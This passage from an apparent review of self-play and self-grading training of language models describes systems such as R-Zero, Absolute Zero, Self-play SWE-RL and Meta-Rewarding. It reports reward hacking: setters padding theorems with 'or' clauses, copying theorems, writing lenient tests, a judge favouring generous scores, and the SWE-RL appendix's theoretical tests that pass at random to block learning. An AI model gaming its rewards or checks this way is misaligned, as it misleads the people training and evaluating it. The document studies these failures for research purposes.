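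For the two Qwen models, more than three-quarters of the gain came in the first round. In that round, using a trained setter instead of an untrained one added 3.7 points for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 1.5 for the larger one, but less than a point for either OctoThinker model. Part of the improvement therefore comes from practising on questions that the base model can already write.

The questions did get harder. Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each round and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. The agent from the end of round one scored 59% on the first round's questions and 47% on the third's. The accuracy of the majority-vote labels fell over the three rounds, from 79% to 69% to 63%. A check with Google's Gemini gave lower figures, which appear below with the results of a variant in which one network plays both roles.

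| Round | Separate copies: score | Separate copies: correct labels | Shared weights: score | Shared weights: correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.06 | 71.0% | 47.31 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.44 | 56.2% | 46.95 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.12 | 48.8% | 45.57 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.52 | 42.2% | 43.89 | 33.8% |

The third-round score differs slightly from the one in the previous table, as it does in the paper. Separate copies did better in every round, and sharing weights made the labels worse from the start. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model becomes overconfident when it answers questions generated by its own network. This is one of the few direct comparisons of shared and separate weights, but it covers only two roles and one model size.

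Huang told VentureBeat that the decline in label accuracy was a fundamental problem for this kind of training and called R-Zero a proof of concept. But wrong labels don't fully explain why scores eventually fall. A model with 0.6 billion weights began to get worse when 70.6% of its labels were still right, while the model with 4 billion weights was improving with only 48.8% of its labels right.

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that R-Zero's repetition penalty fell during training even as its questions became more alike, both within and across rounds. The penalty compares only the wording of questions in the same batch, so a setter can avoid it by rewording a problem or reusing an old one in a later round.

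### Self-Guided Self-Play

A perfect checker eliminates wrong labels, so any remaining problems with the questions must have another cause. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, whose compiler checks every step of a proof. They collected 3,323 target theorems, stated in Lean without proofs, and asked how many a model could eventually prove. R-Zero has no such targets, because its setter can write about anything in mathematics.

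The Self-Guided Self-Play method starts with three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights already trained on Lean. One copy is the setter and another is the agent. The third, called the Guide, is a frozen judge that scores the setter's theorems, while the compiler scores the proofs.

In each round, the setter sees every target theorem that the agent has not yet proved and writes one related, simpler theorem for each. The agent makes eight attempts at every target and every new theorem. It then trains on its successful proofs, but only for theorems it proves in at most half of its attempts. The setter's reward is a product:

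setter's reward = solve-rate score × quality score

The solve-rate score is 1 − *p*. It drops to zero if no attempt succeeds or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% of the batch. For the quality score, the Guide rates three things: relevance to the target (0 to 5), complexity of the conclusion (0 to 4) and whether any premises are redundant (0 or 1). If complexity is 3 or 4, the quality score is zero. Otherwise it is

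quality score = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

with a minimum of zero. Suppose the agent proves a new theorem in two of eight attempts, and the Guide gives it 4 for relevance, 1 for complexity and 0 for redundancy. Its quality score is 6 and its reward is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5, which the program then rescales relative to the rest of the batch. A tangled theorem that the agent proves once has a higher solve-rate score, 0.875, but a complexity rating of 3 reduces its reward to zero. Multiplying the scores, instead of adding them as Multi-Agent Evolve does, means that difficulty cannot make up for a quality score of zero. The rubric is stricter about complexity than about relevance, since a tidy theorem with no connection to the target can still get 4 out of a possible 8.

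### What the long run achieved

Bailey and colleagues compared Self-Guided Self-Play with reinforcement learning on the target theorems alone, after testing three versions and choosing the best. They counted a theorem as solved if the agent had proved it at least once, plotted the number solved against the number of outputs the model had generated, and fitted an S-shaped curve to estimate where the total would level off. The estimated ceiling was 7% higher for Self-Guided Self-Play, which passed the ceiling for reinforcement learning alone in fewer than 80 rounds.

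After 4 million generations, the reinforcement-learning run had failed to prove 1,346 theorems. Self-Guided Self-Play proved almost 10% of these within 8 million generations. This result is encouraging but overstates the difference between the methods, because Bailey and colleagues chose theorems that the first run had failed to prove. A second reinforcement-learning run, especially a longer one, would probably have proved some of them too.

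After 6.3 million generations, or about 200 rounds, the 7-billion-weight model had proved more of the theorems than the 671-billion-weight version of the same prover could prove in four attempts at each. By then the small model had made about 1,600 attempts at each theorem, training on its successes along the way. The result shows that a small model can make a lot of progress on a fixed set of problems with enough computing time, but it doesn't show that this model had become better than the large one at proving new theorems.

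Self-Guided Self-Play also had a good deal of outside help. It used the Lean compiler and a set of target theorems, from which GPT-5 mini had removed those that seemed impossible to prove. The base prover followed the Guide's format only 54.7% of the time, so Bailey and colleagues fine-tuned it on 2,048 well-formatted examples from GPT-4.1 mini, after which it did so over 99% of the time. They also wrote the rubric that the model uses for scoring, after a long trial run in which they read the setter's theorems, looked for flaws and changed the prompt to penalize them.

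### Removing one part at a time

Without the quality score, the setter began to write theorems whose conclusions were long strings of statements joined by "or". Over 80% of its theorems eventually had such conclusions, compared with less than 10% of the targets, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of a target's. "A or B or C" is true if any one part is true, so a setter can make a theorem hard by hiding a provable part among others that are false or irrelevant. Lean correctly accepts the proof, and the solve rate doesn't reveal the problem.

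This version gave the agent more solvable theorems to train on than the full method did, yet the agent proved fewer targets. The fitted asymptote was 65.5%, against 67.1% with the quality score. Bailey and colleagues advise caution about differences below 1.1%, the amount by which the estimate varied when they refitted the curve to random halves of the data. The 1.6-point gap is larger, but the estimate for the full method also fell by 1.6% when they removed the last 30% of its run. Refitting one run also doesn't show how much a second run would differ. The full method was ahead throughout training, which makes a real benefit more likely. There is much stronger evidence that the questions degenerate than that the agent proves many fewer targets as a result.

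The target theorems seem to matter more than the quality score. Without either, the setter still produced many theorems of suitable difficulty, but the agent did no better on the targets than with reinforcement learning alone. The agent did substantially better when the setter had the targets but no quality score.

Freezing the setter is a simpler way to stop it from exploiting its reward. A frozen setter beat reinforcement learning alone but did worse than a trained setter, even one without a quality score. The agent soon mastered the kinds of theorem that the frozen setter wrote, which left little to train on except the targets.

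Whether the setter keeps learning also depends on how the agent trains. When Bailey and colleagues trained the agent with CISPO, which compares attempts in groups as GRPO does, the agent's *output entropy* collapsed. Output entropy measures how varied the agent's attempts are, and is separate from the entropy reward in Agentic Self-Learning. As the agent became overconfident, it made nearly the same attempt at a theorem every time, so most solve rates moved to zero or one. The setter earns no reward for theorems at either extreme, so it stopped learning. The final result was essentially the same as training with CISPO and no setter. With the original training method, entropy stayed stable and the setter kept learning.

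Chae and colleagues saw output entropy fall in Absolute Zero as well. It fell more slowly when they froze the setter, perhaps because the shared network was then learning from only one role. Bailey and colleagues suggest rewarding varied output or penalizing movement away from the original model, but did not test either.

### Questions with the same solve rate

Two equally hard questions can teach different things, and *CompassPlay* (2026) tries to measure that difference directly. For a new question with a verified solution, the program computes the gradient, which is the direction to move the weights to make that solution more likely. It then computes the gradient for a reference solution to a problem that matters. The setter's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. Only questions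 with mixed results are eligible.

The first test replaced Absolute Zero's reward with this one and used 32 mathematics problems with known solutions as the reference. Over three runs of each version, the average rose from 56.91 to 58.41 on coding tests and from 47.72 to 50.37 on mathematics tests. Computing gradients takes time, so at an equal budget of 69 GPU-hours the leads were only 1.0 points on coding and 0.7 on mathematics. Another result counts somewhat against solve-rate rewards in general. A single run in which the setter earned no reward averaged 48.03 on mathematics, slightly better than with Absolute Zero's reward.

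In the second test, which used the 3,323 Lean theorems, the setter saw a theorem the agent had already proved, and that theorem's proof was also the reference. The easiest way to match a proof's gradient is to copy the theorem. By round 75, 96% of the eligible questions were near-copies, many with only the names changed. The setter in Self-Guided Self-Play has less to gain from copying because it sees only unproved theorems, and every attempt to prove a copy of one will usually fail.

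Multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the wording differed from the original brought the copying rate below 0.5%. The agent then needed 93 rounds to prove as many theorems as an agent trained with a 1 − *p* reward proved in 150, and it used 40% fewer GPU-hours. By round 150, however, the two agents had proved 2,031 and 2,010 theorems, in a single run each. Rewarding novelty alone did worse than rewarding difficulty, so the gradient score seems to help.

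## Tasks that come with a check a computer can run

Lean can check a proof without a model's judgment, but only for statements written in Lean. In a more general approach, the setter writes ordinary code along with each task, and running the code determines whether an attempt succeeded. The setter can write a program and set the task of predicting what it returns, or describe a task in words and write a program that checks the result.

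Running a piece of code establishes what it outputs. If the setter asks what Python returns for the length of the word "baharat", the answer is 7, even if all eight of the agent's attempts give 6. But running the code can't establish that the question was worth asking, or that the code correctly checks the task as written. A setter could write the task "sort these names by surname" and then write code that compares the agent's answer with a list sorted by first name. The code would run without errors and mark correct answers wrong.

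### Absolute Zero's three kinds of task

Every task in Absolute Zero comes from a program, an input and the output that the program returns for it. Zhao and colleagues hide one of the three and ask the agent to supply it. Suppose the setter writes this function and proposes the input "banana":

```
def f(word):
    kept = [c for c in word if c not in "aeiou"]
    return "".join(kept)
```

Python runs the function and returns "bnn". In a *deduction* task, the agent sees the function and "banana" and has to predict the output, so only "bnn" is correct.

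In an *abduction* task, the agent sees the function and "bnn" and has to find an input that produces it. The training program runs the function on whatever the agent proposes, so "banana" and "bunion" are both correct. So is "bnn", since it has no vowels to remove. An agent that notices this can copy the output and succeed every time, but the setter earns no reward for a task that the agent always solves.

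An *induction* task hides the function from the agent. The setter takes a stored function and writes several inputs for it and a short message describing what it does. The inputs might be "tree", "audio", "sky" and "Oslo", for which Python returns "tr", "d", "sky" and "Osl", and the message might be "Remove the vowels." The agent sees the message and the first two input-output pairs, writes its own function, and passes only if that function gives the right output for all four inputs. The hidden pairs prevent the agent from passing by listing the answers it has seen. But an agent that also removes capital vowels would return "sl" for "Oslo" and fail, although its function follows the message more faithfully than the original does. Zhao and colleagues place no constraints on the message, so nothing in the system would catch this mismatch between the message and the function.

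Before accepting a new program, the system runs it to check that it finishes without an error and returns something. It rejects programs that use certain packages that could damage the computer's environment. It then runs the program a second time and requires the same output, because a program with random results has no single correct answer. Two runs are a weak test, since a program that returns heads or tails at random passes half the time, and one that gives a different result once in a hundred runs passes about 98% of the time.

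The loop starts from one trivial example, a function that returns its input unchanged. The untrained model writes an initial stock of tasks. After that, the setter's prompt contains a few stored tasks and an instruction to write something different. For induction, the prompt contains a single stored program. The agent's reward is 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a badly formatted one.

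One update then trains both roles on all three kinds of task. It works like the update in Multi-Agent Evolve, but keeps a separate average reward for each of the six combinations of role and task type, instead of one for each role.

### Absolute Zero's results by model size

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks. The overall score is the average of the coding and mathematics averages.

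| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion weights | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5 (general), 7 billion | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 7.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 3.2 |

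The larger Coder models gained more overall, but only because of mathematics. Their coding gains were 3.7, 5.0 and 3.6 points, which did not rise with model size. Practice on small Python programs helped surprisingly much with mathematics, possibly because the models already had mathematical ability that they weren't using. The 14-billion-weight Coder model started with a lower mathematics score than the 7-billion one. Alibaba's instruction-trained version of the general 7-billion model scores 37.0 on the same tests, close to what Absolute Zero reached.

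Zhao and colleagues report that their best 7-billion-parameter Absolute Zero model scored 50.4, beating the previous best model's 48.6, although that model had trained on 57,000 curated problems. However, the Absolute Zero model started from Qwen2.5-Coder, while the previous best started from general Qwen2.5. Absolute Zero scored only 46.8 when it started from general Qwen2.5. Its lead was much clearer among models that started from Qwen2.5-Coder, where the best competitor scored 44.3.

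The researchers also removed parts of the method in experiments with the general 7-billion-parameter model. The overall score fell from 46.8 to 43.8 without induction tasks, and to 43.3 with deduction tasks alone. Removing the stored examples from the setter's prompt also reduced it to 43.8. Leaving the setter untrained lowered the score by only 1.4 points, so variety in the tasks seems to matter more here than teaching the setter to aim at the right difficulty.

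### Self-Challenging agents

Absolute Zero's tasks are about code, so running the code gives the correct answer. When a task is to change a customer's order or find something on a website, the setter also has to write a test, and the test may be wrong. *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires the setter to supply evidence that its test works.

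Their setter first explores an environment with the same tools that the agent will use. In a simulated online shop, for example, it can look up a customer and their orders. It then writes a task in four parts:

- an instruction, such as a request to exchange a steel water bottle for a glass one;
- a verification function, which looks at the database afterwards and checks the item returned, the replacement and the payment method;
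- an example solution, written as a series of tool calls;
- three failure cases, such as the same exchange with the wrong replacement.

The filter runs everything and keeps the task only if all the code works, the example solution passes the verification function and every failure case fails it. If something goes wrong, the setter sees the error message and can revise the task.

The filter kept 47.7% of tasks when it required only a verification function that ran. Requiring a working solution as well reduced this to 9.5%, and adding the failure cases reduced it to 5.2%.

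One of the researchers then read 50 of the agent's attempts for each version of the filter, all from the online shop. Requiring a solution removed many impossible tasks, but it increased the number of failed attempts that earned a reward. This happened because a very lenient verification function passes almost any solution, so it gets through the filter more often than a strict one. Some functions gave a pass even when the agent did nothing. The failure cases fixed this, and the researcher found no wrongly rewarded attempts among the 50 for the full filter.

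A sample of 50 can't rule out a true rate of up to about 6%, and even a low rate matters when the agent usually fails. If the agent succeeds in 10% of its attempts and the test wrongly passes 5% of the failures, 31% of the rewarded attempts are failures. The main experiments trained only on rewarded attempts, so these failures would end up in the training data.

The opposite error remained common. Many instructions left out something the agent needed, such as which of several recent orders to return. Running the example solution can't reveal the omission, because the solution already specifies the order. In this kind of training, though, an unrewarded attempt only wastes effort.

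Zhou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 800 generated tasks and 12,000 attempts, and tested it on existing benchmark tasks. They compared it with an earlier method, Proposer-Agent-Evaluator, in which the same model writes only an instruction and judges success by reading the attempt.

| Environment | Before training | Model as judge | Self-Challenging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 20.3% | 27.6% | 31.8% |
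| Web browsing | 16.2% | 14.0% | 44.9% |
| Online shop | 8.9% | 9.8% | 13.0% |
| Airline | 2.5% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| Average | 12.0% | 12.9% | 23.5% |

The average nearly doubled, but web browsing accounts for 62% of the improvement. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of replacing a judge with code, because the earlier method's setter doesn't explore the environment before writing a task.

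Much of what the model learned was specific to one environment, such as how to pass arguments to a particular hotel-booking tool. Training one model on all four environments worked no better than training a separate model on each. The researchers also got a better agent by training on tasks they had built from hand-written examples and inspected themselves than by training on the same number of tasks the model wrote. The task setter was a fixed copy of the model, so this experiment shows that a model can write useful tests, but not what happens when training rewards it for the tests it writes.

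### Planting and repairing bugs in real software

Self-play SWE-RL trains a single network both to break software, as the setter, and to repair it, as the agent. It takes most of its tests from existing software. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026), Wei, Sun and colleagues gave a model with 32 billion weights a collection of real code repositories, each already installed and able to run.

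Suppose a repository handles dates. The setter finds the existing tests, works out how to run them and confirms that they pass. It then deletes the code for leap years, so that tests involving 29 February fail, and removes those tests to hide the bug. It submits five files: the change that creates the bug, the change that weakens the tests, a list of the test files, a script that runs them and a program that reads the results.

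The system checks the submission by running it. The tests must pass on the original code, enough of them must fail once the bug is added, and some of the failures must disappear when the tests are weakened. The system also restores the changed files one at a time. If restoring a file doesn't make any failing test pass, that file wasn't part of the bug, and the system rejects the submission.

The agent gets the broken software and the removed tests, but no written description of the bug. Before the agent starts, the system deletes the repository's history so the agent can't look up the original code. When the agent finishes, the system restores the original test files, so changing the tests won't help. It then gives a reward of 1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. A failed repair can become a new bug for the agent to fix.

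The setter loses 1 point for an invalid bug and 0.8 for one that the agent always or never repairs. Otherwise its reward is 1 minus 1.8 times the solve rate, so a bug that the agent fixes once in eight attempts earns 0.775. Rewarding the setter for any valid bug worked almost as well as this formula, perhaps because a single noisy number carries little information about what made a bug hard. The instructions mattered more. When the prompt only asked for bugs, the setter made trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. It did better when told to remove substantial pieces of code or undo past changes.

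After training, the model scored 10.4 percentage points higher on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and 7.8 points higher on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Wei and colleagues put the typical standard error on SWE-bench Verified at about 2%, so the 10.4-point gain is unlikely to be chance. The model also stayed ahead of one trained on the same repositories with issue descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. Training on a saved set of bugs from earlier runs worked less well than having the model keep writing new ones.

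SWE-bench Verified is no longer a very reliable measure, however. According to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026 on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. These faults make the absolute scores hard to interpret, but they matter less when comparing two versions of the same model. The gain on SWE-Bench Pro is separate evidence of improvement.

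This method uses no human bug reports, but the repositories contain years of human work, including the tests. These human-written tests are an important safeguard. In an appendix, Wei and colleagues explain how a setter with full control of the tests could stop the agent from learning anything. The setter could write a test that passes at random 20% of the time, which would give the setter close to its best possible reward whatever the agent did. Requiring the same result on every run wouldn't help, because the test could compute a number from the text of the agent's code and pass or fail based on that number.

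Fixed tests don't fully solve the problem either. A setter could put the random failure in the software and scramble the code so thoroughly that the agent can't find it. A setter could also get stuck on one kind of task, such as multiplying longer and longer numbers as the agent improves. Wei and colleagues present these strategies as theoretical, not observed. They recommend basing tasks on large amounts of varied real code and keeping the setter close to its original instructions.

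### Search and tool agents

In *Agent0* (Xia, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the agent can run Python while it solves mathematics problems, but the grade comes from a majority vote among ten answers, as in R-Zero, and not from Python. On the divisibility problem from the first section, the agent could use Python to add 33 and 20 correctly, and the wrong answer, 53, could still win the vote. *Agent0* reduces the effect of questions on which the vote is close, and rewards the setter for questions that lead the agent to use Python. Access to Python raised the mathematics score of an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model from 49.2 to 53.2 before any training, and training then raised it to 58.2.

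In *Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026), the setter searches Wikipedia and writes a question with a short answer, which the agent's answer must match exactly. The setter's reward is highest when exactly one of five attempts matches. A question with a wrong reference answer can therefore earn the full reward if exactly one attempt makes the same mistake. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that requiring support from the retrieved passages reduces such errors but doesn't eliminate them.

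The 3-billion-weight agent averaged 0.326 on seven question-answering tests, almost the same as the 0.327 of Search-R1, which trained on human questions and answers. With 7 billion weights, the agent scored 0.372 and Search-R1 scored 0.384. The main comparison uses the larger agent's best round, which was its second. Its score fell to 0.360 in the third.

*Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to choose the right tool and fill in its arguments. The setter invents a request, a menu of tools and the correct call. Simple checks confirm that the chosen tool is on the menu, no required argument is missing and the argument values appear in the request. The agent then earns partial credit for matching the name, arguments and values in the setter's call. This grading compares the text of the two calls without running either, so it can't show that the call would do what the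 user wanted. The setter's reward also depends partly on the agent's own rating of how well the request and the call fit together. Acikgoz and colleagues report a 92.5% relative improvement over the starting model. A rise from 20% to 38.5%, for example, would be an improvement of that size.

| System | What decides whether an attempt is correct | Main outside input |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Running a program the setter wrote | Python interpreter |
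| Self-Challenging | Running a test the setter wrote | Tools, databases and web pages |
| Self-play SWE-RL | Running tests from the repository | Real software and its tests |
| Agent0 | The agent's most frequent answer | Python interpreter, used only as a tool |
| Dr. Zero | Exact match with the setter's answer | Wikipedia and a search engine |
| Tool-R0 | Match with the setter's tool call | A list of subject areas, fixed consistency checks |

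### Wrong tests and tasks without tests

Models often test their own work badly. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examines 249 runs in which coding agents submitted faulty programs for finite element analysis, a way of simulating physical structures. In some of these runs, the program had passed the agent's own checks before it failed the independent ones. The agents weren't being trained, but if their own checks had been the reward, training would have reinforced these faulty programs.

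People write bad tests too. Zhou and colleagues found that 40% of the airline tasks in their human-written benchmark counted as solved if the agent did nothing, and removed them. Nobody reads most of the tasks in a self-training loop, so a similar mistake could go unnoticed for many rounds. Failure cases help, but they cover only the mistakes the setter thought of. A model that doesn't realise an exchange has to go back to the original payment card will probably leave that rule out of both the verification function and the failure cases.

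Many useful tasks have no obvious test. Absolute Zero excludes programs with random results, and Dr. Zero uses only questions with short factual answers. Wei and colleagues gave their agent tests instead of written bug reports, partly because a program can't easily judge the quality of free-form text. They also doubt that such training can improve a model's communication with people unless the model keeps learning from human language. A program can check that an explanation of a bug is under 200 words and mentions the right file, but not whether a programmer who reads it will understand what went wrong.

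## The judge: how a model grades its own work

Unlike a program, a language model can score an explanation of a bug for clarity. It is less obvious why the score should help when the same model wrote the explanation, because one might expect a model that can spot flaws in an answer to avoid them in the first place.

Self-grading can help because checking an answer is sometimes easier than finding it. For example, multiplying 89 by 97 is easier than finding the factors of 8,633. A model often gives both right and wrong answers to the same question, so a judge can help if it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, even if it can't reliably solve the problem itself.

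### What filtering can gain

Suppose 40% of a model's answers to a question are right. As a judge, the model accepts 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers it accepts 32 right ones and 18 wrong ones, so 64% of the accepted answers are right. If training makes the model reproduce this filtered mix, and the judge's error rates hold, filtering again gives 83%, and a third pass gives 93%. Each pass changes the odds of a right answer by the same factor:

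new odds = old odds × (share of right answers accepted ÷ share of wrong answers accepted)

Here the factor is 80 ÷ 30, or about 2.7. If the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often, the factor is 1 and filtering doesn't help. If it accepts wrong answers more often, training makes the model worse. Filtering also can't help if the model never gives a right answer, because the judge has none to select.

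In *Mind the Gap* (2024, presented at ICLR in 2025), Song, Zhang and colleagues call this improvement the *generation-verification gap*. It is the model's average score after filtering or reweighting its answers by its own grades, minus its average score before. In the example, the first gap is 64 − 40 = 24 points. They reweight the answers to each question separately, so a judge can't create a gap by throwing out hard questions. They also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible, here 24 ÷ 60 = 40%.

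The gap is a better measure of self-grading than the change in test scores after training, because training can raise scores for other reasons. In the first round of one experiment, models with 7 and 14 billion weights improved by more than the gap because they also learned to put answers in the required format.

### Where the gap exists

Song and colleagues measured the gap in seven series of Qwen, Llama and Yi models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Each model answered every question 128 times and graded each answer once. On school and competition mathematics, medium-sized and large models had a positive gap if they reasoned before grading. With some grading methods, the relative gap rose steadily with the computing power used to train the model.

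The paper concludes that small models can't improve themselves in this way, which is a little too strong. Most grading methods produced no gap for the smallest models, but another table lists a gap of 3.39 points for a Qwen-2 model with 0.5 billion weights. The grade there was the probability the model assigned to the word "Correct".

The gap also depends on how capable the judge is relative to the agent. When Song and colleagues used different models for the two roles, the gap widened with a more capable judge. It narrowed with a more capable agent, because the agent's remaining mistakes were harder to spot. A fixed judge in a self-training loop therefore becomes less useful as the agent improves.

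Two other kinds of task gave very different results:

| Qwen-2 model | Trivia: accuracy | Trivia: gap | Sudoku: accuracy | Sudoku: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 13.87% | 0.04 | 0.62% | 0.04 |
| 7 billion | 29.09% | 0.79 | 2.09% | −0.07 |
| 72 billion | 41.45% | 0.28 | 8.82% | 16.99 |

The trivia questions came from Natural Questions, and the gaps are for the better of two filters. Song and colleagues had expected almost no gap on these questions, since a model that never learned a fact can't check it either. The Sudoku results are more surprising, because only models with about 70 billion weights benefited from filtering, even though checking a completed grid is much easier in principle than filling one in. For the largest Qwen-2 model, filtering raised accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%. The researchers suggest that most models have seen examples of checking mathematics but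 not of checking Sudoku.

Later work complicates the result for facts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognize a correct statement before they could produce the answer themselves. When training moved on to unrelated facts, they kept the ability to recognize the correct statement longer than the ability to produce the answer. A gap between recognizing and producing can therefore exist for facts a model has partly learned, and it shrinks once the model knows them well.

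Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in commercial models. GPT 5.4 was right half the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When shown scores to judge, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. If those rates held for its own answers, discarding the answers it rejected would raise its accuracy from 50% to 87%. Davidson and colleagues did not test this, and the rates probably wouldn't hold, because the researchers supplied the incorrect scores and a model's own mistakes are likely to seem more plausible to it.

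They also found that when training replaced an old fact with a new one, the models gave the new answer but often accepted both as correct. A judge in a loop may therefore keep accepting an answer that the agent has learned not to give.

### When "better at judging" is misleading

It is easy to make misleading comparisons between percentages for answering and judging. Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) had three models write sentences containing given words, such as "dog", "frisbee", "catch" and "throw", in *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation without External Supervision*. People marked the sentences, and each model judged whether its own sentences met the requirement.

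| Model size | Sentences that were right | Judgments that were right | Always giving the more common verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 billion weights | 27% | 42% | 73% |
| 3 billion | 39% | 54% | 61% |
| 11 billion | 60% | 66% | 60% |

Pang and colleagues conclude that evaluation is simpler than generation for models of every size. But the last column, calculated from the first, shows that the two smaller models would have judged more accurately by rejecting every sentence. Only the largest model did better than it would have by giving every sentence the same verdict.

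The smaller judges may still have been useful. A judge that accepted every right sentence and 79% of the wrong ones would also be 42% accurate, and filtering with it would raise the share of right sentences from 27% to 32%. A judge that accepted 42% of the right sentences and 58% of the wrong ones would have the same accuracy, but filtering with it would lower the share to 21%. Predicting whether self-grading will help therefore requires knowing how often the judge accepts right sentences and how often it accepts wrong ones.

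In other, more informative experiments, Pang and colleagues had a model answer reasoning questions again whenever it judged its first answer wrong. Accuracy rose on eight of the twelve tasks reported in the main text, fell on three and stayed the same on one. They then used a model's evaluations of its own answers as the reward in reinforcement learning, which raised average accuracy on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 31.23% to 37.09%. Even small models' evaluations of their own answers are evidently useful on some tasks.

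### Why the gain runs out

The worked example reaches 93% after three passes because it assumes the judge's error rates never change, but in practice they do. Song and colleagues repeated the cycle of answering, grading and training with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion weights, and the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. Larger models did not take noticeably longer to reach this point.

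The reason is clearest with a judge that always gives the same verdict on the same answer. Every wrong answer left after the first pass is one the judge has already accepted, so it will accept them all again and accuracy will stay at 64%. Real judges are partly random, so the effect is less extreme, but the mistakes that survive are still disproportionately ones the judge can't detect.

Training on the accepted answers also made the model's answers less varied. The chance of getting at least one right answer rose each round when the model had a few attempts per question, but fell when it had many. Song and colleagues suggest that the judge may reject rare correct answers, so the model settles on a wrong one.

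Combining grading methods can help. For the Qwen-2 model with 1.5 billion weights, grading by the probability of "Correct" gave a gap of 5.27 points, grading by a written evaluation with a score gave 2.78, and keeping only answers that passed both gave 7.68. The methods make partly different mistakes, even though the same model applies them.

### Self-Rewarding and Meta-Rewarding models

Two projects from 2024 set the pattern for training a model on its own grades. Their scores are now mainly of historical interest, but later systems still have the same problems.

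For their Self-Rewarding method, Yuan and colleagues first trained Llama 2, a model with 70 billion weights, on 3,200 human-written replies and 1,630 examples of grading. The model had written the grading examples itself, and the researchers kept those whose scores matched people's ranking of the answers.

For each new prompt, the model wrote four answers and graded each one three times on a five-point scale. The program paired the answers with the highest and lowest average grades. It then trained the model on these pairs with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other, without a separate reward model.

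| | After the human seed data | After one self-graded update | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Agreement with human rankings, as a judge | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length, in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

Yuan and colleagues count three iterations, but the model's own grades drove only two of the updates. The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2, a test in which GPT-4 compares answers to 805 prompts. Model judges tend to favour long answers, so length may explain some of the improvement. The researchers also compared answers without knowing which model had written them, and they too preferred the later versions. The model improved little or not at all in mathematics and logical reasoning.

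The model became a better judge even though the self-graded updates didn't train it to judge. Most of the improvement came from the grading examples in the seed data, which raised its agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%. The two self-graded updates added 3 points. The wording of the grading prompt mattered even more. Before the model was trained on the grading examples, a different five-point prompt gave only 26.6% agreement, compared with 65.1%.

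Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* that this kind of training levels off because it doesn't train the judge directly. They therefore gave the model another role, the *meta-judge*, which compares two gradings of the same answer and chooses the more accurate one.

The model writes seven answers to each prompt and grades each answer eleven times. The program then finds the answer with the most varied grades, and the meta-judge compares that answer's gradings in pairs. The program uses the results to rate each grading, much as chess organizations rate players. DPO then trains the model to prefer the top-rated grading to the bottom-rated one, alongside the usual training on answers.

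Four rounds of training with a meta-judge raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 22.9% to 39.4%. Self-Rewarding training with similar controls on length reached 35.5%, so the meta-judge accounts for about 4 of the 16.5 points gained.

The evidence that the judge improved is weak. On 170 pairs of answers, its agreement with GPT-4 was 57.4% after four rounds, compared with 56.0% for the original model and 53.0% for the Self-Rewarding version. With so few pairs, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. In a second test, each judge picked its own best and worst answers, and GPT-4 compared them. The two methods scored almost the same, at 64.5% and 64.4%.

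The meta-judge had also developed a strong bias towards higher scores. When two gradings gave different scores, it preferred the higher one 63% of the time at first, but almost 98% of the time after one round of training. This bias rewards the judge for grading generously instead of accurately. Over two rounds, the judge's average grade rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, leaving little room to distinguish good answers from better ones. Wu and colleagues trained the judge only in the first two rounds and used the last two to train the agent alone.

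### Attempts to repair the method

Other early experiments also soon had problems. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) tested a version of Llama 3 that judged its own answers over three rounds. Its win rate rose from 20.3% to 21.8%, then fell to 16.9%. The experiment used the same prompts in every round, which may have contributed to the decline.

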